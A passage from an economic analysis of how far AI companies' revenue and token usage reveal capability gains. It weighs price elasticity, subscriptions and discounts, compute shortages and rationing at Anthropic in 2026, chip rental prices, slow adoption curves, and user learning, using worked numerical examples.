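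The token count rises by half in both cases, but only the better model lets the seller raise its price as well. When price and quantity rise together, that is good evidence that demand has increased, although the cause could be new customers or a rival's failure rather than a better model. When the price falls, the analyst has to estimate how many extra tokens the lower price alone would have produced. If the whole 40 per cent fall on Vercel had been a price cut, an elasticity of −1.1 would predict about 1.8-fold growth in tokens, leaving little of the increase to attribute to better models. An elasticity of −0.2 would predict only about 1.1-fold growth, leaving most of the increase unexplained.

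### Subscriptions, discounts and sales below cost

Subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra for another request, so elasticity estimates based on token prices do not apply to them. Peterson cites an OpenAI study of firms that were already using ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, whose output tokens grew about fourfold by March 2026. If they had kept the same number of seats at the same fee, OpenAI's revenue per output token would have fallen by about 75 per cent. An analyst can estimate subscription revenue by multiplying seats by the fee per seat, and report tokens per seat separately to show how heavily each seat is used. Upgrades to a more expensive plan are better evidence of value than extra tokens, unless a usage limit forced the upgrade.

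Introductory discounts can make use rise sharply and then fall, even if the model has not changed. Suppose a seller offers a new model at half price for three months, and the price elasticity of demand is −1.1. Use would be about 2.1 times its normal level during the offer, then fall by 53 per cent when the offer ended.

Discounts are also hard to find in price data. Zhu found one model with three prices at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the regular price on a comparison site, and the prices resellers charged. Large customers may also get discounts through private agreements. If these discounts grew during the period Zhu studied, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index. Where possible, the analyst should use the prices customers paid and record when each discount began and ended.

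Some sellers may also charge less than it costs them to run their models. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that current pricing is consistent with companies putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. Peterson reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, well above its revenue for the year. Customers' payments therefore did not cover the company's costs, but it may not have lost money on each token, because developing new models adds large costs beyond those of serving customers.

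It is risky to infer technical progress from a low price, because the company may be selling below cost. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for 55 cents per million input tokens, 96 per cent less than OpenAI's o1. Du argues that no company could profitably sell reasoning at that price if it were inherently expensive, and concludes that o1's high price reflected market power. That is plausible, but it assumes DeepSeek was making a profit.

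Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate technical progress by looking at open-weight models, whose hosts compete closely and have little profit margin to cut. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year. If hosts were selling at a growing loss, the estimate would overstate progress. But open-weight prices are still a better guide than closed-model prices, because a company with high margins can cut its prices sharply without any technical advance.

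### What sellers earn and what buyers gain

Revenue measures the part of AI's value that sellers capture, and strong competition can shrink that part while the total value grows. Suppose a law firm has 100 contracts a month to check, and each costs 500 dollars of staff time. The only company selling a model that can do the work might charge 200 dollars per contract, earning 20,000 dollars a month and saving the firm 30,000. Then several rivals release equally good models, and the price falls to 10 dollars. The sellers' combined revenue drops to 1,000 dollars a month, while the firm's saving rises to 49,000. The models still do the same work, but an analyst looking only at revenue would see a 95 per cent fall.

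Competition has also increased in the real market. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026. Weak revenue growth is therefore poor evidence against capability gains unless the analyst can show that competition did not pass those gains on to buyers. To measure the buyers' share of the gains directly, the analyst would need to know what the same work cost without AI, such as the 500 dollars in the law firm example.

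OpenAI and Anthropic were valued at 852 billion and 965 billion dollars in spring 2026. Peterson calculates the revenue each company would need in ten years for its future cash flows, discounted to the present, to equal its valuation. If investors require a 15 per cent annual return and the companies eventually keep 25 per cent of revenue as cash, they would need combined revenue of 2.79 trillion dollars a year. With a 10 per cent return and a 40 per cent cash margin, they would need 733 billion.

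Peterson concludes that selling access to models could produce that much revenue, but only under demanding assumptions. Even 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI only about 53 billion dollars a year, so most of the required revenue would have to come from API usage fees. If the world spent 5 trillion dollars a year on AI software and services, the two companies would need between 15 and 56 per cent of it. Peterson does not predict that these requirements will be met or assume that investors have valued the companies correctly, so a high valuation is weak evidence of capability.

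The companies are also looking for ways to earn money from what customers do with their models. OpenAI has begun selling advertising, has proposed charging for results in scientific work, and owns a stake in the holding company Thrive Holdings. This income can grow even if token use and prices don't, so an analyst should exclude it when splitting revenue into price and quantity.

The gains from a model can also appear in another company's accounts. Peterson describes a project in which GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40 per cent cut in the cost of producing one protein. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share. If OpenAI earned only the price of the tokens, its revenue would be almost no guide to what the discovery was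 worth.

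## Allowing for compute shortages and rate limits

Splitting revenue into price and quantity shows how many tokens customers bought, but not how many they would have bought if the seller had had more chips. Let $D$ be demand, meaning the use that customers would pay for at the current price, and let $K$ be the most that the seller's computers can serve. Observed use $U$ is the smaller of the two:

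$$U = \min(D, K)$$

While demand exceeds capacity, usage can grow only if the seller adds data centres, gets more tokens out of each chip, or moves chips from research to customers. Usage data from such a period therefore measure supply and give only a lower bound on demand.

### Demand up tenfold, capacity up threefold

Suppose a seller can serve 100 trillion tokens a month, exactly as many as its customers want. It then releases a much better model. Over the next year, demand grows tenfold but capacity only triples, and capacity keeps tripling every year after that.

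| Trillion tokens a month | Demand | Capacity | Observed use | Growth in demand | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | | |
| After one year | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| After two years | 1,200 | 900 | 900 | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| After three years | 1,500 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 1.25-fold | 1.7-fold |

After one year the seller is turning away 70 per cent of demand, but an observer who sees only the use figures would conclude that the better model had merely tripled demand. In the second year demand almost stops growing, yet use triples again, mostly because the seller is catching up with existing demand, so growth looks steady. In the third year demand grows slightly faster than in the second, but growth in use falls sharply because capacity overtakes demand. The observer might wrongly blame a disappointing new model.

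Capacity can also be short for only part of the day. Suppose a seller's computers can handle 10 million requests an hour, and customers want 14 million an hour during eight working hours and 4 million an hour the rest of the time. The seller uses 60 per cent of its capacity over the day but still turns away 18 per cent of requests. 22V Research (2026) assumes 60 per cent utilisation for Anthropic in 2026, which alone doesn't rule out a serious shortage.

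### How sellers ration

A company without enough capacity has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive computing power elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. It can also ration in less visible ways, and each method affects the data differently.

| What the seller does | Revenue | Tokens | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
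| Sets hourly or weekly limits | Steady on flat fees; some customers upgrade | Heavy users bunch just below the limit | Work stops midway and resumes when the limit resets |
| Makes users queue or slows the service | Falls only if customers leave | Shift towards nights and weekends | Longer running times for the same work |
| Delays or restricts a new model | Comes late or from few customers | Stay on older models | Harder tasks appear later than benchmarks suggest |
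| Raises prices | Can rise while use falls | Flat or falling | Low-value tasks disappear |
| Substitutes a smaller model | Unchanged on flat fees, lower on usage fees | May not change | More failures and repeated attempts |

A usage limit on a flat-fee plan is weak evidence of a compute shortage, because almost every such plan needs a limit and users would not have paid for some of the usage it blocks. A limit that tightens at peak hours or disappears when new chips arrive is much better evidence. Restricted access to a model is ambiguous too, because developers also hold models back for safety reasons.

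A large enough price rise formally ends the shortage, because $D$ includes only what people would buy at the current price. Usage may then be flat because the higher price keeps customers out, and an analyst who ignored the price would mistake this for a lack of interest.

Substituting a smaller model is the hardest response to a compute shortage to detect. Subscribers pay the same fee and may use the same number of tokens, but they get worse answers. Benchmark scores don't reveal the change either if the testers used the full model. An outsider would have to run the same test on the consumer product every week to detect it.

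### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to the five-hour limits that Claude Code subscribers already had. In February 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) predicted that Anthropic would far outgrow OpenAI despite being held back by a lack of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by early April paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic had capped use during peak hours and was scheduling its own training around them. It also shifted towards usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), so it was rationing through prices as well as limits.

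The shortage resulted partly from caution. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. He signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term.

On 6 May, in remarks that Parekh quotes from the New York Times, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big. AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO* (2026) explains that the 80-fold figure was first-quarter growth scaled up to a year, but wrongly claims that demand was eight times higher than planned. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled in the quarter, from 9 billion to more than 27 billion dollars, and tripling every quarter for a year produces 81-fold growth. Smooth tenfold growth over the year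 would have taken the run rate to 16 billion dollars by the end of March. The run rate was therefore about 1.7 times the plan, which is still a large error for a company that has to order chips months ahead.

These figures come from customers whom Anthropic was already rationing, so demand must have exceeded the plan by more than revenue did. But the plan for the whole year was reasonable. Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October is about nine times the level at the start of the year. Much of the growth came earlier than Anthropic had expected.

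On the day of Amodei's remarks, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of new capacity within the month, including over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that run most AI models). Anthropic immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for its paid plans, stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models. SpaceX could spare the data centre because it had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Musk's account in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

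*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus shows Anthropic agreeing to pay 1.25 billion dollars a month for capacity in two clusters. That was about a third of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the time, which suggests how badly it wanted the chips.

The new chips were only part of the reason for the higher limits. The limits took effect the same day, probably before most of the chips were available, and Anthropic also credited its other recent computing deals. Competition may also have contributed, because when Anthropic had capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

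Anthropic's revenue growth did not speed up once the new capacity arrived. Its run rate grew by about 44 per cent a month in the first quarter, but by only about 15 per cent a month from mid-May to the end of July. The shortage could still have been real, because the doubled limits applied to flat-fee plans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that roughly 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses paying for what they used. The effect of the doubled limits should therefore appear mainly in tokens per subscriber, which Anthropic has not published. However, the API limits for Opus also rose. If a lack of chips had been the main limit on revenue, the new capacity should have prevented at least some of the slowdown.

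### Signs of unmet demand

The most direct test is to compare use before and after a seller lifts a limit. Suppose subscribers who regularly hit the limit used 100 units a week before the limit doubled and 160 afterwards, while those who never came near it went from 20 to 22. Use was rising by 10 per cent anyway, so without the limit the heavy users would have used about 145 units in the earlier period. The limit was therefore blocking at least 31 per cent of the use they wanted, and possibly more, because some of them will have hit the new limit too. The same comparison for API customers, who pay for each token, would measure demand that people were willing to pay for.

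Outages are easy to find but harder to interpret, because both compute shortages and software faults cause them. Outages that cluster on weekday afternoons suggest overload, while those caused by faults should be more evenly spread or follow software updates.

Customers who reach a limit may also go to a rival. If a programmer reaches their Claude Code limit in the afternoon and finishes the job with OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI's token count rises although its models haven't improved. Hourly data can reveal this, because a rival's usage should jump during an outage or peak-hour cap and then fall back. Adding up usage across companies removes much of the distortion, as it does for revenue.

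Spillover also helps show how widespread a shortage is, because customers have nowhere to go if every seller is full. OpenAI's offer to double its limits suggests it had capacity to spare in spring 2026, or was willing to take some from other work. SpaceX's chips also had room for more work. Colossus 1 had reportedly been running at 11 per cent utilisation, compared with over 40 per cent at other companies, according to Parekh. That figure measures how much of the chips' theoretical computing power a training run uses, so it does not mean that 89 per cent of them were switched off. But it suggests that computing power was unevenly distributed that spring as well as scarce.

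An order backlog is the value of contracts a company has signed but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's commercial backlog reached 677 billion dollars in September 2026, up 73 per cent in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Google's cloud backlog passed 500 billion dollars in July, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026). A shortage would make a company's backlog grow faster than its sales, as Microsoft's did.

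However, many of these orders come from AI developers. Anthropic alone has committed to at least 475 billion dollars of future cloud purchases, Kahn reports, while its own customers' outstanding commitments came to about 10.8 billion dollars in June, less than one quarter's revenue. Cloud backlogs therefore reflect, to a considerable extent, the demand AI companies expect, and are poor evidence that users are waiting for service today.

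Cloud sales also depend on how a company divides its chips. Microsoft told investors that it supplies its own Copilot products first, then its research, and gives the remainder to Azure, its cloud business. O'Laughlin and colleagues quote the company as saying that Azure's growth figure would have been over 40 per cent if Azure had received every GPU that came online in the second half of 2025. Azure's lower actual figure therefore partly reflects Microsoft's allocation of chips rather than customer demand.

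### How tight capacity was in late 2026

Demand for cloud computing was still growing very fast in the autumn. Azure's revenue rose 48 per cent to 33.2 billion dollars in the third quarter (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Google Cloud's revenue doubled to 31 billion dollars, and Alphabet's capital spending reached a record 51.4 billion (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Google, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, was also renting chips from SpaceX, so it wanted more computing power than it had. Microsoft's capital spending was 45.2 billion dollars, below its forecast of more than 50 billion, but late deliveries could explain the shortfall as easily as weaker demand could.

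The price of renting a chip is a more current measure. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The B300 rented for $10.87 an hour in late November, 24 per cent below its mid-October peak, according to an index of completed deals from the data company Ornn, reported in SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

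SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* found that some startups had more servers than they could use.

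None of this proves that demand fell. For most of 2026, developers and large cloud companies tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter rentals, so the summer's high prices came from a small number of deals. According to 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis attributes November's fall in rents to new supply, including about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers lost because of American export rules. Even after the fall, rents for Nvidia's B200 were 48 per cent higher than in late August. Anthropic may have returned the H200s because it had better chips, not because it had too many.

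Musk responded that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply, and that prices had fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs. SpaceX profits from high rents, so this claim deserves some suspicion. But Musk also said that SpaceX was looking to rent GB300s immediately to run Grok, which is some evidence against a general glut.

By early December 2026 the shortage had probably eased for small customers and short contracts, but not for the largest clusters. Usage growth from the first half of the year is best treated as a lower bound on growth in demand, especially for Anthropic. Autumn figures are a better guide to demand, though the rental market doesn't show directly whether Anthropic or OpenAI was still turning requests away.

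### Does more compute mean more revenue?

O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast AI companies' revenue from their computing capacity, on the grounds that "more compute means more revenue". The variables that 22V Research lists show what this leaves out:

**revenue = capacity × share sold to customers × utilisation × tokens per unit of capacity × price per token**

Revenue rises in proportion to capacity only if the other four factors stay the same, and in Anthropic's accounts their combined effect changed a great deal. According to Parekh, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing costs were only 4 times as high. Someone who knew those costs in advance and assumed revenue would grow as fast would have predicted about $3.1 billion, but Anthropic booked $11.6 billion. On a log scale, spending on computing accounts for about half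 of the growth in revenue, and higher revenue per dollar of computing accounts for the rest.

The gap is wider for the computing that serves customers. Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose 135 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 2.4 billion dollars, while revenue rose about 14-fold. Revenue per dollar of serving cost therefore grew about sixfold. These figures measure spending, and a dollar may have bought more computing power in 2026 than in 2025. If a dollar bought twice as much, Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold rather than fourfold in the year to the second quarter, and revenue still grew almost twice as fast.

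How a company allocates its chips can also make a forecast wrong. O'Laughlin and colleagues used Microsoft's growing stock of rented computing power to predict that its revenue would accelerate. They admit that they were wrong, because Microsoft kept more of its chips for its own products. Their prediction about Anthropic was more accurate, at least until the company stopped gaining share in the third quarter.

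Even a close match between compute and revenue would not show that compute drove revenue. Companies rent the capacity they expect to sell, so the two would rise together even if no customer had to wait. A better test would use capacity that arrives early or late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a construction delay. O'Laughlin and colleagues report several delays at OpenAI's data centres. If capacity was holding OpenAI back, its revenue growth should have dipped during the delays and recovered when the sites opened. Revenue growth did slow in early 2026 and pick up in the third quarter, but newer models arrived too, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether capacity was the cause.

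Under the minimum formula, at a fixed price $p$, one more unit of capacity adds $p$ to revenue as long as demand exceeds capacity, and nothing once capacity exceeds demand. The claim that more compute means more revenue therefore holds only for a company with customers waiting.

Compute also affects revenue more slowly, through training. Anthropic spent several times as much on computing for research as on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and better models should eventually increase demand. Adjusting revenue for a company's total compute would therefore remove part of the capability effect that the check is meant to find, so it is better to adjust only for the capacity available to customers.

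### When spare capacity inflates use

Too much capacity can inflate usage figures, the opposite effect of a shortage. Anthropic must pay for much of its future computing whether or not it uses the chips, so serving another token on an idle chip costs it very little. Any seller in that position has a reason to increase use through free trials, higher limits, discounts or automatic features. Suppose a seller has capacity for 300 trillion tokens a month but paid demand for only 200 trillion. If it gives away 80 trillion, use rises by 40 per cent while revenue and paid demand stay the same. If it released a new model that month, an observer could easily attribute the increase to the model.

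Chip rental prices can help to show whether a cut in token prices reflects spare capacity. According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent between late August and late November 2026, while rents for the B200 rose by 48 per cent. If Anthropic had cut prices to use up idle chips, rents should have fallen as well. Competition or cheaper ways of running the models are more likely explanations, at least for the period before rents began to fall in November.

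Spare capacity could be a bigger problem in 2027. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Anthropic is encouraging business customers to sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Under such a contract, revenue can hold steady while use falls, and a customer well below the minimum may run extra jobs because it has already paid for them. Those tokens would count as paid use in any data the seller published, so an analyst would need to know how many customers were spending less than their minimum.

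## Allowing for slow adoption and for users who learn

Even with plenty of chips and stable prices, revenue would lag behind capability, because people need time to hear about a tool, try it and fit it into their work. With practice, users can also get more out of the same model. Revenue can therefore keep growing after models stop improving.

### How revenue outlasts progress

The share of people using a successful technology usually follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, explained this shape in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Some buyers discover a product independently, for example through advertising, and others copy people who already have it:

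$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (a + bF)(1 - F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual customers who have adopted, $a$ is the strength of independent discovery and $b$ is the strength of imitation. Imitation matters little at first because there are few people to copy. It then speeds up adoption until hardly anyone is left to adopt. With $a$ set to zero, this is the logistic curve, which flattens as the adoption rate approaches its ceiling.

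Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, found average values of 0.03 for $a$ and 0.38 for $b$ across 213 published estimates. Suppose a product with those values will eventually have a million customers, and that it stops improving at the end of year 3. The table shows yearly revenue in two cases, with growth over the previous year in brackets. In the first case, every customer spends $1,000 a year. In the second, new customers spend $250 in their first year, $500 in their second and $1,000 a year after that.

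| End of year | Customers who have adopted | Revenue, constant spending | Revenue, new customers start small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | $151 million | $77 million |
| 4 | 23% | $233 million (55%) | $138 million (80%) |
| 5 | 33% | $331 million (42%) | $216 million (56%) |
| 7 | 55% | $549 million (25%) | $413 million (33%) |
| 10 | 81% | $813 million (10%) | $714 million (15%) |

Revenue grows more than fivefold in the seven years after the last improvement, or more than ninefold if customers start small. With constant spending, the yearly gain in dollars keeps increasing until year 7, four years after the last improvement, so a growing gain doesn't show that the technology is still improving.

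New business customers explain only part of AI's actual revenue growth. Adoption among Ramp's customers spread at a rate of about 0.66 a year, which can at most roughly double the number of adopters in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold a year. Much of the rest must have come from higher spending per customer, which fits the ninefold increase that Sacra reported among Anthropic's existing customers. Some of that increase could come from customers who had started small, as in the table's last column, rather than from better models.

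### Lags in corn and electricity

Hybrid corn is one of the best-documented cases of slow adoption. *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1943) covers 259 farmers, all but two of whom adopted the new seed between 1928 and 1941. It yielded about 20 per cent more than ordinary seed, yet only about a tenth of the farmers had tried it by 1933. Most began with a small plot and took three or four more years to switch their whole crop to hybrid seed.

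Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-curves to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrids. In Iowa the share rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years. In Alabama the rise began about a decade later and took roughly twice as long. It started late mostly because breeders had to develop a different hybrid for each region and began with the most profitable regions. Similarly, a law firm that first buys AI in 2026 may have been slow to act, or earlier models may not have been good enough for its work.

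Electric motors spread slowly because factories had to change around them. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when owners put a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

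Firms can buy a technology decades before they reorganise around it, as happened with electricity. There is no reason to expect a 40-year lag everywhere with AI, because it needs no new building and a better model can reach customers overnight.

### One curve or many

You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve or whether "frontier AI in general just saturates". If each level starts its own curve, revenue can keep growing as long as models keep improving, but if there is only one curve, growth will fade even if benchmark scores keep climbing. They leave the question open, but suggest that the next levels might be AI that can carry out large projects or automate office work well beyond programming.

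With many curves, revenue is a sum:

$$R(t) = \sum_i m_i\,F(t - \tau_i)$$

Capability level $i$ arrives at time $\tau_i$ and makes AI useful for additional work worth $m_i$ dollars a year. Adoption for that work then follows its own S-curve. In the earlier example, the first level opened a market of $1 billion a year. Suppose a second level arrives in year 3 and opens another $3 billion, and a third arrives in year 6 and opens another $9 billion. Revenue in year 9 is $3.4 billion, compared with $741 million from the first level alone. It more than doubles by year 12, even if no fourth level arrives.

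Early on, total revenue is a poor guide to whether growth follows one logistic curve or several in succession. On a logistic curve, a product at 5 per cent of its ceiling has a growth rate only about 6 per cent higher than one at 10 per cent, a difference too small to see in revenue figures pieced together from leaks. Supporters of either view can also explain away a surprise, by raising the ceiling of the single curve or by adding another curve. A better test is whether a new model leads long-standing customers whose spending has levelled off to spend more on work they had never given to AI. If it does, a new curve has probably begun.

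You and Bye also argue that if scores and revenue both grow briskly and the two companies pass $300 billion a year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze in August 2027. In August 2026, the whole industry's revenue was a little under twice that of the two companies. At the same ratio, it would be about $570 billion when the two companies reached $300 billion, so wider adoption would need to add another 75 per cent. That is plausible if prices hold. But if the best models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and prices would probably fall, so use might grow enormously without revenue reaching a trillion dollars.

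Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so the useful question is how to make the trials faster. Two of the three argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

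Fast revenue growth doesn't refute this view, because Kapoor and colleagues are writing about the transformation of society. A company can buy a billion tokens in a week and still take years to change how its departments work together. Their view also doesn't require a single curve, since there could be many that all rise slowly.

Slow adoption affects the amount of revenue much more than its long-run growth rate. If new levels arrive at regular intervals and each opens $g$ times as much work as the one before, revenue will eventually grow $g$-fold per interval, however slowly users adopt each level. If each year's level opens three times as much work as the last, and $a$ and $b$ take their average values, revenue would triple every year but would be only about 2 per cent of what the models could earn if everyone adopted at once. An analyst can therefore reasonably compare growth rates during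 a long period of steady progress, but any change in the pace of progress will appear late in revenue.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models on OpenRouter jumped around the releases of models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens there. These jumps are good evidence that customers switch quickly when it takes almost no effort. They are weaker evidence for many adoption curves, because a new model can gain share by taking over work that an old one already did.

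### What 58 companies reported

For *Working with AI*, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, which can slow adoption. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole process, while others moved staff to tasks that models could not do, such as reviewing code or judging a sales prospect.

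AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) adds that the interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI. The less valuable ones included help with presentations and quick data queries, which fitted into the working day without changing it. A director at a hotel services company explained that "the individual doesn't have the authority to change the work".

People most often complained of having too much AI output to review, with 49 mentions. Employee resistance had 43, the need for expert review and testing had 42, and regulation had only 4. These counts don't measure how serious each obstacle was, and the sample could not include companies that regulation had kept from using Claude. Still, the counts fit the argument about organisations better than they fit the example of clinical trials.

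Limited time for human review can hide a large gain in capability. Suppose a legal team has 10 hours a week to check contract summaries, at 15 minutes each. It can approve 40 a week, whether the model writes 50 or 200. A model that writes 200 uses about four times as many tokens, but the team's useful output stays the same until someone changes the process. If the team assigns another person to review for 10 hours a week, output doubles, and an outsider might attribute the increase to a newer model. A more reliable model can also raise output by making review faster. If each check takes five minutes, the team can approve 120 summaries a week. AI Founders overlooks this when it argues that a better model only lengthens the queue.

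Wilmers and colleagues found the same limit inside Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese account, reports that staff resistance, uneven workloads and a lack of support led companies to shelve working automation, and that a law firm went back to its old process. These cases are strong evidence that a capable model is not enough for lasting adoption, and a benchmark would still have counted them as successes.

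The link between reorganisation and value is less certain. Companies may reorganise around the uses that already look most promising, in which case the value came first. Faisal notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make the sample representative. All were Anthropic's customers, so it left out companies that had tried Claude and dropped it entirely.

### Do experienced users succeed more because they have learned?

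Individuals may also need time to get good results. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points among conversations on the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

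People who had used Claude for longer were also more likely to work with it step by step, and less likely to hand over a task with one instruction. Anthropic had earlier guessed the opposite. These users may have learned that Claude does better with feedback, which would help explain their higher success rate.

Anthropic acknowledges that selection could also explain the gap. People who signed up early may be more technical, and those who got poor results may have left. Even the adjusted gap could come entirely from people leaving. Suppose nobody improves with experience, and half of all newcomers succeed 75 per cent of the time while the other half succeed 57 per cent of the time, for an average of 66. If 80 per cent of the first group but only 30 per cent of the second remain after six months, the average among those who stayed is 70 per cent, which produces the 4-point gap.

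The adjustments don't rule this out, because two people doing the same task on the same model can still differ in skill or patience. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early groups of users on OpenRouter stayed far longer than later ones, which suggests that people who join at different times are different kinds of users. Selection can also hide learning. If experienced users bring harder versions of the same task, their success rate understates how much they have improved. The success ratings are also uncertain, because Claude makes them and may recognise success more easily when a user writes clearly.

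We think some learning is likely, since people improve with most tools, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't establish how much. Suppose that learning explains the whole 4-point gap between experienced and new users, that new users succeed 62 per cent of the time, and that experienced users' share of conversations grows from 10 to 50 per cent. The overall success rate would then rise by 1.6 points, from 62.4 to 64 per cent, even though the model stayed the same. An effect of that size could not explain why unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, though OpenAI's researchers may learn more than the average Claude user.

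Learning could have a much larger effect on what people delegate. If experience causes the rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share of Claude Code sessions that run without step-by-step approval, the same shift in experienced users' share of use, from 10 to 50 per cent, would raise the overall share of such sessions from 22 to 30 per cent. An analyst could easily mistake that increase of more than a third for the effect of a better model.

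### Telling better models from wider use and learning

Following people who joined in the same month, including those who later leave, removes the effect of newcomers. This alone can't separate learning from better models, because the group gains experience while the models improve. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same Anthropic employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but that increase could reflect learning, better models or both.

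Comparing users who joined at different times helps separate the effect of better models from the effect of learning. Suppose people who joined in January succeed 60 per cent of the time in their first month and 70 per cent in July, while people who join in July start at 66 per cent. If the two groups are alike, better models account for 6 of the 10 points and learning for 4. But if the July group is less skilled and would have scored only 58 per cent in January, better models account for 8 points and learning for 2. Success rates alone can't settle which is right, so the analyst also needs information about the two groups, such as their occupations or their scores on a common task.

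An analyst can also compare the same customers shortly before and after a release. Learning and adoption are mostly gradual, so a sudden jump is more likely to come from the new model. Suppose a group of customers completes 1,000 tasks a week when a model is released, and that number has been growing by 1 per cent a week. At that rate, they would complete about 1,083 tasks a week eight weeks later. If they complete 1,300, the release may have added about 20 per cent. This comparison requires weekly data on completed tasks and a release with no change in prices or usage limits around the same time.

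This comparison fails if customers try a new model out of curiosity and then lose interest, or if they put off work while they wait for it. It also misses slow effects, which may be why Claude Code's longest runs showed no jump at releases. A longer comparison would catch more slow effects, but user learning and rival releases would also affect the results more.

An old model can serve as a control if the seller keeps it available. The seller would randomly assign users to the old or the new model, without telling them which, and compare the results on the same dates. Any change over time among users of the old model would reflect learning and other general changes, and the difference between the groups would measure the new model's effect. If success on the old model rises from 60 to 64 per cent over six months and the new model reaches 70, learning and other general changes account for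 4 points and the new model for 6.

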